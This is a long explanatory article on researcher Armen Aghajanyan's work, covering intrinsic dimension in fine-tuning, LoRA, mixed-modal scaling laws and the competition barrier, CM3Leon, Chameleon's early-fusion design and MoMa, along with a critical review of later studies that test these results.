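# Armen Aghajanyan: his work and views on scaling, open weights and the pace of AI

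## Early career and research on fine-tuning, 2016–2021

Armen Aghajanyan is a machine-learning researcher who worked at Microsoft and at FAIR, the research lab of Facebook (now Meta), and later co-founded Perceptron AI, which builds models for cameras and robots. At Meta he worked on Chameleon, a model that reads and produces text and images. Much of his research concerns how much data and how many adjustable values a model needs to learn something. His views on open models and the pace of AI draw interest because he has trained large models at one of the biggest AI companies and measured how they improve with size.

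### From early papers to Facebook

In an interview from about 2023 with Itel.am, an Armenian technology site, Aghajanyan said that he began programming at about 12 and at 16 followed Stanford lectures on using machine learning to drive a car. In high school, he wrote a publication, and Misha Bilenko of Microsoft offered him an internship. He then worked at a startup and studied part-time at "Washington University", probably the University of Washington in Seattle. He next took an offer from a team working on language models, and in 2018 he joined Facebook. The account is his own and gives few dates. *SoftTarget Regularization* (Aghajanyan, 2016) lists his affiliation as Dimensional Mechanics of Bellevue, Washington, which is probably the startup he meant.

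The paper deals with over-fitting, in which a neural network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Early in training, a network that sorts dog breeds confuses similar breeds, and Aghajanyan thought these mistakes held useful information about which breeds resemble each other. His method therefore mixed the correct labels with a running average of the network's own earlier predictions. *Charged Point Normalization* (2016), from the same month, added a term that pushes training away from its recent positions so that it does not stall on a flat stretch. *Convolution Aware Initialization* (2017) proposed a new way to choose an image network's starting values. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it reached 96.31% accuracy, a small gain over the 96.18% that the same network reached with a common starting scheme.

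His work then moved to language, starting with a Microsoft paper on representations that do not depend on any one language. At Facebook, he worked on papers about semantic parsing, which turns a request into a structured command, and MARGE, a model that learns by reconstructing a text from related texts.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are units of data such as pieces of words. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters. RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model that Aghajanyan used in several papers, has 355 million parameters. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict tokens in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it for a particular use on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand labeled sentence pairs.

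In 2020 fine-tuning was unreliable: two runs that differed only in their random starting conditions could end with very different results. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020), Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues argued that ordinary fine-tuning also damages general knowledge from pre-training, because the model keeps only what the immediate task needs. Their method, R3F, adds random noise to the numerical form of the input and penalises the model if its output changes. Earlier methods searched for the most damaging noise at each step, which took far more computation. On a test of summarising Reddit posts, R3F beat the best previous system by about 4 points of ROUGE-1, a score for the words shared with a human-written summary. A follow-up by other researchers, *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022), reused the paper's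 measure of the damage.

### Intrinsic dimension

A model with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily memorise a few thousand examples, yet fine-tuned models often do well on new ones. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) proposed that fine-tuning needs only a tiny fraction of the model's degrees of freedom. They used a method from *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), in which Chunyuan Li and colleagues trained networks within small random subspaces of the parameter space.

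The method replaces the model's D parameters with a much shorter list of d trainable numbers:

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ holds the D pre-trained parameters, z is the short list, and P is a random projection that spreads each number in z across the whole model. P stays fixed, and training changes only z. Since z starts at zero, training starts from the pre-trained model. Storing P as an ordinary table would take 1.42 terabytes for RoBERTa-Large with d = 1,000, so Aghajanyan and his co-authors used the Fastfood transform, which applies a random projection without storing the table. In a second version, they used a few of the d numbers to scale the change in each layer separately, which lowered most of the estimates.

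The intrinsic dimension, written d₉₀, is the smallest number of trainable parameters, d, that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. For each model and task, Aghajanyan and his co-authors did 100 training runs with d between 10 and 10,000.

In the best-known result, RoBERTa-Large needed 207 trainable numbers on MRPC, a task with about 3,700 training examples in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 on QQP, a similar task with about 363,000 pairs of questions. The smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896 on each task, and BERT-Base, an older model from Google, needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP.

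The 90% threshold makes the MRPC figure look stronger than it is. Full fine-tuning brings RoBERTa-Large to about 91% on MRPC, so the target is about 82%. About two thirds of the pairs mean the same thing, so a program that always answered "yes" would score about 67%. Training the 207 numbers therefore achieves roughly three fifths of full fine-tuning's gain over that baseline. A random projection is a crude way to search, though, and a better method might need fewer numbers.

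*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) later helped to explain how so few numbers can be enough. It defined intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random plane is certain to meet the set of solutions. If a model has a million weights and the task requires only that they add up to 1, almost any random direction leads to a solution, so one trainable number is enough. A low intrinsic dimension means, roughly, that the task puts few constraints on the parameters. Under the strict definition, any solution set of limited extent gets the full dimension of the space, so measured values depend on a tolerance such as the 90% rule.

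### The effect of pre-training and model size

To see why the intrinsic dimensions were low, Aghajanyan and his co-authors trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks after every 10,000 updates. It fell steadily during pre-training, even though the tasks were not part of the pre-training. Easier tasks had lower values throughout. They interpreted pre-training as learning a compression scheme for language tasks, in which a better model allows a shorter description of a new task. With RoBERTa-Large, the description of MRPC takes less than a kilobyte.

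Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*. In their analysis, the required dimension depends on the distance and direction from the starting point to a solution, and on how sharply the error rises around that solution. Pre-training may lower the intrinsic dimension partly by giving fine-tuning a better starting point.

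Larger models also had lower intrinsic dimensions. The evidence for this is weaker, because the 2020 comparison used existing models that differed in training method as well as size. An experiment that varied only size would have been ideal but was too expensive. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) came closer by comparing different sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5. On grade-school mathematics, the larger models reached 95% of their best performance with fewer trained parameters.

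### What the generalisation bound shows

The 2020 paper also gives a generalisation bound, a guarantee about performance on new data:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + O(√(d/m))

Here m is the number of training examples, and O means "up to a constant factor". The formula does not include D, the total number of parameters, so a model with 355 million parameters can have the same guarantee as a small one if both train the same number of values.

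Leaving out the constant, the extra term is about 0.24 for MRPC and 0.05 for QQP. But the proof multiplies d by the logarithm of the number of settings each value can take, which is about 22 for ordinary 32-bit numbers. This factor raises the MRPC term above 1, making the guarantee uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The QQP term rises to about 0.22, so its guarantee is loose but still informative.

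The bound also covers only models trained through the random projection. Aghajanyan and his co-authors acknowledged that nobody had proved that ordinary fine-tuning stays within such a small space. They did find that checkpoints with lower intrinsic dimension scored better on new data and had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. But those checkpoints mostly came later in pre-training and would probably have been better for other reasons too. This evidence does not fully support the word "explains" in the paper's title.

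### Influence on LoRA

Six months later a group at Microsoft turned the idea into a practical method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, cited the intrinsic-dimension work as an inspiration. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension, r, is the rank. A full update to a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 trains about 151 million numbers, while a rank-1 update trains 24,576. Using r = 4 on some of GPT-3's matrices shrank the file for one fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Its quality matched or exceeded that of full fine-tuning on most of the reported tests.

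The step from intrinsic dimension to LoRA is an analogy, and Hu and colleagues presented it as a hypothesis. Intrinsic dimension is how many numbers one has to train, while rank is the number of independent directions in the change to each weight matrix. An update that multiplies a fixed random matrix by a single trainable number has dimension 1 but usually full rank, so evidence that one is low is not automatically evidence that the other is. LoRA also learns its directions, whereas the 2020 method draws them at random. This gives LoRA an advantage in larger models, where random projections are hard to train, and *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses LoRA to measure intrinsic dimension for this reason.

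Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by John Schulman and colleagues, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA matched full fine-tuning when it was applied to all the layers and had enough trainable parameters to hold the information in the data. It fell behind on datasets that exceeded this capacity. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other.

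In reinforcement learning, where a model tries answers and receives a reward, even a rank-1 LoRA was enough. Schulman's explanation is that each attempt gives the model roughly one bit of information, whether the answer was right. An experiment with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable numbers.

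Morris and colleagues, working partly at FAIR, went much further with a method close to the 2020 one. They passed a short list of trainable numbers through fixed random matrices. Training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Supervised training on worked solutions, also with 13 numbers, reached only 83%. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Qwen's pre-training data may also have included similar problems, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers. The tests covered only mathematics.

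The clearest evidence on the other side is in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026). They trained models to follow procedures with many branches, such as booking travel or handling an insurance claim, and had another AI model grade the conversations from 1 to 5. On travel booking, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for task success, and the best of four LoRA ranks scored 2.54. On insurance claims, the most complex procedure, the scores were 4.47 and 2.10. LoRA was applied to all the layers and the training sets were small, so the two conditions from Thinking Machines do not easily account for the failure. But Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, and the travel gap narrowed when a different model graded the conversations.

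On travel booking, rank-32 LoRA predicted held-out text better than full fine-tuning did but followed the procedure less well. Thinking Machines had judged its supervised experiments by prediction error, so its finding that the two methods perform equally well may not carry over to behaviour. Dennis and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning changed the weights in a high-rank way. This is evidence against the low-rank assumption behind LoRA, but for the reason given above, it does not refute a low intrinsic dimension. These studies suggest that very small updates work best when the pre-trained model can already nearly do the task, and are less reliable when it has to learn a long new procedure.

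### Muppet

In January 2021, a month after the intrinsic-dimension paper, Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Muppet*, added a stage of training before fine-tuning. They trained the model on about 50 labelled tasks at once, mixing many tasks into each update so that no single one dominated. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, this raised RoBERTa-Base from 78.7% to 87.8%. Gains were smaller on tasks with plenty of data, and BART, another Facebook model, got worse on all three commonsense tests. With fewer than about 15 tasks, the extra stage could do harm, but beyond that results improved roughly in line with the number of tasks.

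## Scaling laws for models trained on several kinds of data, 2021–2023

In 2021 Aghajanyan turned from fine-tuning to the data used in pre-training. Developers usually strip the markup from web pages before training language models on them. In *HTLM*, Aghajanyan, Okhonko and colleagues (2021) kept some of it because it labels the parts of a page, such as the title, which is often a good summary of the article. They removed scripts, styling and other clutter, about 94% of the characters on an average page, and trained a 400-million-parameter model on the remaining 23 terabytes.

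HTLM was trained to fill in missing passages. To get a summary, a user puts an article in the body of a web page, leaves the title blank and adds a number for the title's rough length. Without training on summarisation examples, HTLM beat the best earlier results of this kind on four datasets by up to 8 ROUGE-1 points. The researchers did use up to 50 training examples from each dataset to choose the page template.

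### CM3 and causal masking

*CM3* (Aghajanyan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to whole pages, with links and images in their original places. A separate network turned each image into 256 tokens, one for each small patch, so a single model could read and write both text and images. The data contained 223 billion tokens and 25 million images from news sites and English Wikipedia. The team avoided the wider web because other researchers had found pornography and ethnic slurs in image collections drawn from it.

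Models like GPT-3 predict every token in a text but see only what comes before it. Models like BERT see both sides of a gap but learn to predict only about 15% of the tokens. CM3 combines the two by cutting out a span and moving it to the end:

Original: The bridge opened in 1932 and carries trains.

Rearranged: The bridge GAP and carries trains. GAP opened in 1932

The model still predicts from left to right, but by the time it reaches "opened in 1932", it has already processed the words on both sides of the gap. Most documents get only one or two gaps, though each can be long. The same method can fill in the missing part of a picture, or generate a caption that comes before its image in the page's code.

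The largest CM3 model had 13 billion parameters. It scored 29.56 on FID on MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones (lower is better). OpenAI's DALL-E scored about 28, and its newer model, GLIDE, scored 12.24. CM3 was trained on far fewer images than DALL-E, and it made visible mistakes, such as leaving out a red car mentioned in the caption.

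Aghajanyan later described this direction as a strategic choice. He told Itel.am that when ChatGPT came out, Meta was following the field but was behind. "We skipped the text only," he said, and focused on several kinds of data at once, including text, images, audio, video and code. "We" probably means his own team, since Meta published text-only models, called OPT, in 2022. CM3 appeared ten months before ChatGPT, so competition with OpenAI does not explain why the team started this work, though it may explain why they continued it.

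### A scaling law for one modality

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers had such laws for text and a few other kinds of data, but it was unclear what would happen when one model learned several kinds together. For *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues ran over 250 experiments in two months on a cluster of 768 graphics processors. According to the paper's credits, Aghajanyan proposed the idea, carried out all the training runs and did most of the writing.

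The team used seven modalities: text, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, code, and molecules written as strings of symbols. They counted two datasets as different modalities if a model trained on one had more than three times its usual perplexity on the other. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The models used to fit the scaling laws had between 8 million and 6.7 billion parameters and trained on 5, 10 or 100 billion tokens. The team later used a 30-billion-parameter model as a test.

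For a single modality, the team used the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error, N its number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data. The second term is the cost of a limited model and the third the cost of limited data. A and B set the size of these costs, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. For text and speech, the fitted values were:

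| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.42 | 492.51 | 0.18 | 1,987.40 | 0.22 |
| Speech | 3.02 | 154.45 | 0.31 | 205.10 | 0.24 |

Take a model with 28.35 billion parameters and 22.56 billion tokens of each modality. The formula gives:

Text: 2.42 + 6.47 + 10.48 ≈ 19.4

Speech: 3.02 + 0.09 + 0.67 ≈ 3.8

With 350 million parameters and the same data, the results would be about 27.2 and 4.0. In this range, a larger model improves the result for text much more than the result for speech, which is already close to the lowest value it can reach.

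The paper calls L a loss, which usually means the logarithm of perplexity, but the fitted numbers only make sense as perplexities. The vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so guessing at random would give a logarithmic loss of about 11, and a loss of 19.4 would be worse than guessing. Even as perplexities, the fitted floors are not all realistic, since the floor for code is 0.16 and perplexity cannot fall below 1.

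### The competition barrier

For two modalities in equal amounts, the team started from the average of the two separate laws and added an interaction:

L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½[L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − C + A′/N^α′ + B′/(D₁ + D₂)^β′

D₁ and D₂ are the tokens of each modality. C is the most the model can gain from what the two modalities have in common. The last two terms measure the harm from competition between the modalities, which have to share the same parameters and training. A′, B′, α′ and β′ work like the earlier constants, but the team fitted them separately for each of seven pairs, such as code with text.

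The penalties for mixing two modalities shrink as the model and the dataset grow, while the benefit, C, stays the same. In a small model the penalties are larger than C, so training on both modalities gives worse results than training two separate models. The competition barrier is the point where the penalties equal C, and beyond it mixing gives better results.

For speech and text, the model that reached the barrier with the least compute had 28.35 billion parameters and was trained on 45.12 billion tokens. This is the example above, if the tokens are split evenly between the two. The interaction is zero at the barrier, so the predicted perplexity of the mixed model is the average of 19.4 and 3.8, or 11.6. The paper does not give the constants for pairs of data types, so readers cannot calculate the law's predictions at other points.

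To test the prediction, the team trained models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters on speech, on text, and on both. The largest run used a slightly bigger model and slightly more data than the prediction called for, with about 50 billion tokens. As expected, the 30-billion-parameter model trained on both predicted speech and text better, on average, than separate speech and text models of the same size. The prediction was extrapolated from smaller models, the largest of which had 6.7 billion parameters.

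It was also a single success with one pair, and the size of the gain may depend on how the scores were averaged. Perplexity on a pooled test set is normally calculated from the average logarithm. Two separate models with perplexities of 19.4 and 3.8 would then have a pooled value of about 8.6, well below their simple average of 11.6. If the team compared a pooled score for the mixed model with a simple average for the separate ones, some of the apparent gain would come from the difference in averaging methods. The paper does not specify how the mixed score was calculated.

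In these runs, competing modalities often improved in turns. In one 2.7-billion-parameter run, speech perplexity stayed flat for about 15,000 steps while the overall average kept falling. Larger models had fewer such pauses. Pairs of modalities with a low α′, whose competition fades slowly as models grow, had more pauses and more spikes in training.

All these results share several limits. The team trained the 30-billion-parameter model on fewer than two tokens per parameter, far fewer than developers normally use, and split every mixture evenly between two kinds of data. The tokenisers, which turn images and sound into tokens, were fixed. A different tokeniser would change the perplexities and what the model can learn, because tokenising discards some detail before training begins. Perplexity does not measure ability, and the team did not test whether a model past the barrier answers questions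 or follows instructions better.

### Whether the law has held up

Later work supports the general form of the law more than its prediction that mixing kinds of data eventually helps. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) found that models trained on images and text from the start follow scaling laws much like those of text-only models, with slightly different exponents.

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the 2023 law. It is not fully independent, since Luke Zettlemoyer co-wrote both papers. It used 268 training runs on text, images and audio. The models had up to 8.3 billion parameters and were mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. The paper's law allows for unequal mixtures and repeated data, and lets one modality affect another more than it is affected in return.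 Eight of nine predictions for new runs, including one with a 12.6-billion-parameter model, came within 2.6% of the measured loss. For equal mixtures with weak interactions, the law reduces to nearly the same form as the 2023 one.

The exception is C, which Khandelwal and colleagues left out. They measured the loss on each modality separately and argued that, with unlimited speech data and a large enough model, adding text should not reduce the error on speech any further. Their law still allowed mixing to help at ordinary scales, but they mostly found that it hurt. In a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancel the benefit of about 50 billion text tokens. Text helped the models describe images but made them worse at generating images. Audio had no reliable effect on text, while text slightly hurt audio.

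The newer study therefore found no clear gain for speech and text, the pair tested in 2023. This does not refute the competition barrier, because the fitted models had well under 28 billion parameters and a different design. The estimates of how modalities affect each other are also less certain than the law as a whole, because removing them barely changed the average fit. But the 2023 crossing is still a single result, and these later studies did not reproduce it.

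Other work suggests that model size and the amount of data are not enough to predict where mixing modalities helps. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, kept the amount of each modality fixed and varied how much of it came in matched pairs. In one task, a model received a picture of one digit and a recording of another, and had to give the last digit of their sum. It learned to do this only from matched pairs, and needed thousands of them before it improved at all. A scaling law that included pairing had an error of 3.2%, compared with 10.4% for adapted versions of earlier laws.

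These were small classification tasks, so the numbers may not apply to large generative models. The 2023 speech and text runs used unlabelled recordings and text that was not paired with them. If Ma and Narayanan are right, a model cannot learn from such data what can only be learned from speech and text together, although knowledge from one might still help with the other.

Whether modalities help each other or compete also depends on the difficulty of the task and the design of the model. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), simple tasks in one modality helped with the other, while complex ones competed for capacity. Sharing the attention layers helped the modalities support each other, and giving them separate feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, reduced competition. A barrier measured for one design may therefore differ in another.

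### Memorisation and the choice of data

The mixed-modal runs used each document only once. Aghajanyan also co-authored two papers on how models use their training data. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger language models memorise more of their training data before they begin to overfit. A model can thus memorise data and still generalise for a while, which fits his earlier finding that large models can learn from small datasets without overfitting.

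*D4* (2023) addressed which documents to train on. Its method removes near-duplicates and then selects a varied set from what is left, which saves training compute. A scaling law that counts only tokens doesn't account for this saving, because it treats a billion repetitive tokens the same as a billion varied ones.

Repetition has a similar effect with images and sound. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a second pass over the same image data is worth 63% of a pass over new data, and a third pass 23%. For audio, the third pass was worth 43%. These estimates came from mixtures of experts, which may overfit to repeated data sooner than ordinary models, so the figures could be lower than for the models Aghajanyan studied.

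### CM3Leon

Aghajanyan's public remarks about scaling are mostly about resources. In the Itel.am interview, he said that his team had begun working in a "very high compute regime" since the launch of ChatGPT. He called Armenia's lack of graphics processors a strategic mistake, said that one of his interns had more than the whole country, and described plans to raise money for computing infrastructure there. He did not mention the competition barrier. The papers support less than a general faith in scale. They show that error falls predictably within the tested range and that, for one pair of modalities, a larger model overcame the performance loss from mixing them.

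The main product of this approach in 2023 was CM3Leon (pronounced "chameleon"). Yu, Shi and colleagues presented it that July in *Scaling Autoregressive Multi-Modal Models*, with Aghajanyan as the last-listed author. The model kept CM3's design and took its learning rate and batch size from the mixed-modal scaling work. The largest version had 7 billion parameters and trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, more than 300 per parameter, and its error was still falling when training ended.

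CM3Leon's training had two stages, both adapted from text-only models. In pre-training, the model received related documents from a database alongside each example. Fine-tuning taught it many tasks at once, such as editing a picture from written instructions or answering questions about it. CM3Leon reached an FID of 4.88 on MS-COCO, the best result at the time, with a fifth of the training compute of comparable methods. FID compares whole sets of images, so it does not measure whether each picture matches its caption.

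He also co-authored several related papers. InCoder applied causal masking to code, RA-CM3 added retrieval to CM3, and MEGABYTE used raw bytes instead of tokens. *Jointly Training Large Autoregressive Multimodal Models* (2023) described JAM, which combined existing text and image models.

CM3Leon's score is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 most leading image generators used diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually refines it into an image. Diffusion is still widely used, but general-purpose models can now generate images too. In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, which produces images autoregressively, as CM3Leon did, and Google built it into Gemini. Companies disclose little about how they train these models, so it is hard to know how much Meta's work influenced them.

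## Chameleon, early fusion and a restricted release, 2024

CM3Leon could draw a picture from a caption or write a caption for a picture. Its successor, Chameleon, can also mix text and pictures in one answer, for example by adding a picture after each paragraph of a travel guide. Meta's Chameleon Team, which included Aghajanyan, presented it in the May 2024 paper *Chameleon*, which covers two models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters.

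At the time, most models that could interpret images used late fusion, in which developers train an image encoder and a language model separately and then connect them. VentureBeat explained in *Meta introduces Chameleon, a state-of-the-art multimodal model* that this works well but limits how far a model can combine information from text and images or produce output that mixes the two. Chameleon uses early fusion, in which one model trains from the start on all modalities in a shared sequence. Google's Gemini was the most similar model, but it used separate decoders to produce images.

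### One image and one sentence

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog and asks, "What breed is this dog?" At 512 × 512 pixels, the photograph consists of 786,432 colour values. An image tokeniser turns them into 1,024 tokens, roughly one for each patch of 16 × 16 pixels. Each token is the number of an entry in a codebook, a fixed list of 8,192 visual patterns that the tokeniser learned beforehand. The question becomes a few text tokens. Text and images share one vocabulary of 65,536 entries, including the 8,192 image codes, according to *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava et al., 2024), a follow-up paper that Aghajanyan co-wrote.

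The model receives a single sequence, with the image tokens first and the question after them. In every attention layer, each token can use information from all the tokens before it, so the representation of "dog" can include information from the patches that show the dog's ears and coat. The model then assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, the software picks one entry, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

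The model generates pictures the same way, producing 1,024 image tokens one after another, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The image-generation prompts measured in *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) had only 10 to 22 tokens, so nearly all the computation went into the image.

This design is simple, but it loses detail, probably most of all in small print. Choosing one of 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, so the whole photograph shrinks to about 1.7 kilobytes, compared with 786 kilobytes for the raw colour values.

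Meta trained the models on a dataset of 4.4 trillion tokens, using more than 5 million hours of processing on Nvidia A100 chips. Training made about two passes over the data, for a total of 9.2 trillion tokens. For the last fifth of pre-training, the team gave less weight to the large unfiltered datasets and added smaller, higher-quality ones. On text alone, the larger model beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's earlier language model, on five of eight tests of common sense and reading. Meta had trained Llama 2 on only 2 trillion tokens, though all of them were text.

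### Why training became unstable

Zhu, Loza and Zhu, in *Chameleon*, a Georgia Tech lecture on the paper, describe how the team traced the instability to competition between modalities. The problem arises wherever the model uses a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores z into proportions:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the scores

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the proportions unchanged, so the training error does not stop the scores from drifting upwards. When text and images share the same weights, training can also strengthen one modality's influence by slightly enlarging the numbers that represent its tokens. It can then do the same for the other modality, and both keep growing. Eventually the numbers become too large to store accurately in bf16, the compact 16-bit format used in training. Around 300, for example, bf16 can only store every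 second whole number. The problem appeared mainly in larger models and late in long runs, when a failure is most expensive.

Query-key normalisation limits this growth inside the attention layers. Each token has a query vector q and a key vector k, and the attention score between two tokens is:

score = q · k / √d

Here d is the length of the lists. If all the queries and keys double in size, every score quadruples. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 would get 73% and 27% of the attention, but with scores of 8 and 4 they would get 98% and 2%. Chameleon rescales q and k to a standard size before multiplying them, so larger queries and keys no longer produce larger scores.

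The team also moved the normalisation layers. In Llama 2, each block normalises its input, and the model adds the block's raw output to the running representation x. Chameleon normalises the output instead:

Llama 2: x + Block(Norm(x))

Chameleon: x + Norm(Block(x))

This matters most for the feed-forward blocks, which multiply pairs of values together and can produce very large outputs. The second arrangement limits how much any single block can add to x. A small penalty on Z kept the final scores from growing too large. The 7-billion-parameter model also used dropout, which randomly switches off some values during training.

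### The human evaluation

Existing tests did not cover answers that mix text and pictures, so Meta created its own. Annotators wrote prompts, and the team removed those that were unclear or did not call for a mixed answer, which left 1,048 prompts in 12 categories. The rival systems, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro, answered only in text, so the team prompted them to write a caption wherever a picture belonged, then generated the pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and inserted them. Three annotators compared each pair of answers without knowing which system had produced them.

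Chameleon's preference rate was 60.4% against Gemini Pro and 51.6% against GPT-4V. Such rates commonly count a tie as half a win for each side. If these do, Chameleon beat GPT-4V on only about 34 more of the 1,048 prompts than it lost. Chance alone typically shifts a rate based on that many prompts by about 1.5 percentage points, so the result against GPT-4V is close to a draw. The lead over Gemini Pro is too large to be chance.

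The prompts also favoured Chameleon. All called for answers that mixed text and pictures, and none required reading text in a picture or interpreting a chart, tasks on which a lossy tokeniser would probably do badly. When annotators judged each answer separately, Gemini Pro with added pictures fulfilled the request at least partly more often than Chameleon did. Zhu and colleagues asked whether a single mixed model is needed if a language model and a separate image generator do about as well.

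These results are out of date. OpenAI had announced GPT-4o a few days before the paper appeared, and newer models have long since replaced both models that Chameleon was compared with.

### Aghajanyan's claims about early fusion

In a comment on the paper on X in May 2024, Aghajanyan wrote that the models "were done training 5 months ago" and that the team had "progressed significantly since then", as Tom's Guide reported in *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model*. That puts the end of training around December 2023, so Chameleon was not a response to GPT-4o. He gave no results to support the remark about progress, which makes it harder to check.

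He claimed more broadly that early-fusion models are the future. According to The Decoder's paraphrase in *Meta's Chameleon AI model blends text and images*, he presented Chameleon as a first step in publishing what Meta had learned about the next paradigm of scale. If he is right, early fusion should at least match late fusion as models grow, and developers should come to prefer it.

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* offers the most systematic comparison of early and late fusion. Researchers at Apple and Sorbonne University trained 457 models, most with between 300 million and 4 billion parameters. For both designs, ten times as much compute lowered the error by about 11%. Early fusion was slightly better in small models, but the gap closed as the models grew. Early fusion also trained faster, used less memory and needed fewer parameters for the same compute budget, which makes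 a finished model cheaper to run. After fine-tuning, early-fusion models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% on questions about images, compared with 46.8% for late fusion.

This supports early fusion as a practical choice but does not show that it scales better. The study also did not test Chameleon's design. The study's early-fusion models took in image patches directly, without a codebook, and produced only text, so they avoided both the loss of detail and the difficulty of generating pictures.

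The late-fusion models in this comparison also started from scratch, whereas developers usually choose late fusion to reuse existing models. In a separate experiment, the researchers started some models from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. Models trained from scratch needed fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed data to catch up on image captions, but up to 1 trillion on text and on documents that mix text with images. This head start gives a company that already has a good language model a strong reason not to train from scratch. A company starting from nothing would have to pay for the language model first, so training on text and images together could be cheaper.

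*LlamaFusion* (2024) kept the text parameters of Llama 3 fixed, which preserved its language ability, and added a copy of them that it trained on images. The two sets of parameters interact in the attention layers, so text and images can influence each other throughout the model. This provides one of early fusion's main benefits without training on all the data from scratch.

By 2026 the idea of a single model that reads and produces both text and images had spread, but Chameleon's way of building one had not become the standard. *Wan-Weaver* (2026) describes some recent models that only predict tokens, as Chameleon does, and others that combine this with diffusion for the images. Answers that mix text and images also remain difficult, and *DuoGen* (2026) argues that the field still lacks a systematic way to produce them outside narrow areas. Aghajanyan's prediction has therefore held up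 better on the field's general direction than on Chameleon's design.

### Giving each modality its own parameters

Early fusion takes a lot of compute because one set of parameters has to handle very different kinds of data. *MoMa*, published a few months after *Chameleon* with Aghajanyan as one of three joint first authors, reduced the compute needed by separating some of the parameters. It uses a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several alternative feed-forward blocks (the experts). In MoMa's main version, four experts process only text and four process only images. Within each group, a learned router scores the tokens, and each expert processes the quarter that score highest for it. The attention layers are still shared, so information can pass between text and images.

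Lin and colleagues compared this with a standard 1.4-billion-parameter model that used the same compute per token. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The table shows how many times less compute each mixture needed to reach the standard model's final training error.

| | Overall | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts shared by text and images | 3.0× | 3.0× | 2.8× |
| MoMa: four text and four image experts | 3.7× | 2.6× | 5.2× |

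Separating the modalities helped a great deal with images, but for text it was slightly worse than sharing all eight experts. On text tests of common sense, MoMa averaged 54.2%, the shared experts 54.8% and the standard model 52.4%.

The saving in time is smaller than in compute. In a test with smaller models, MoMa processed 17% fewer tokens per second than the standard model, and the shared experts 9% fewer. If the larger models slow down by the same percentages, MoMa's advantage falls from 3.7 times to about 3.1, and the shared experts' from 3.0 to about 2.7. The extra experts also take up memory, because the mixtures have about 7 billion parameters in total, though each token uses only a fraction of them.

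During training, an expert selects tokens by comparing them with others in the batch, including later tokens from the same document. Those later tokens do not exist yet when the model is generating an answer, so the team trained additional routers to predict the selection. This worked for MoMa. The team also tried letting tokens skip whole layers, which raised the saving during training to 4.2 times but made the finished model worse, because even rare routing mistakes seriously hurt its performance.

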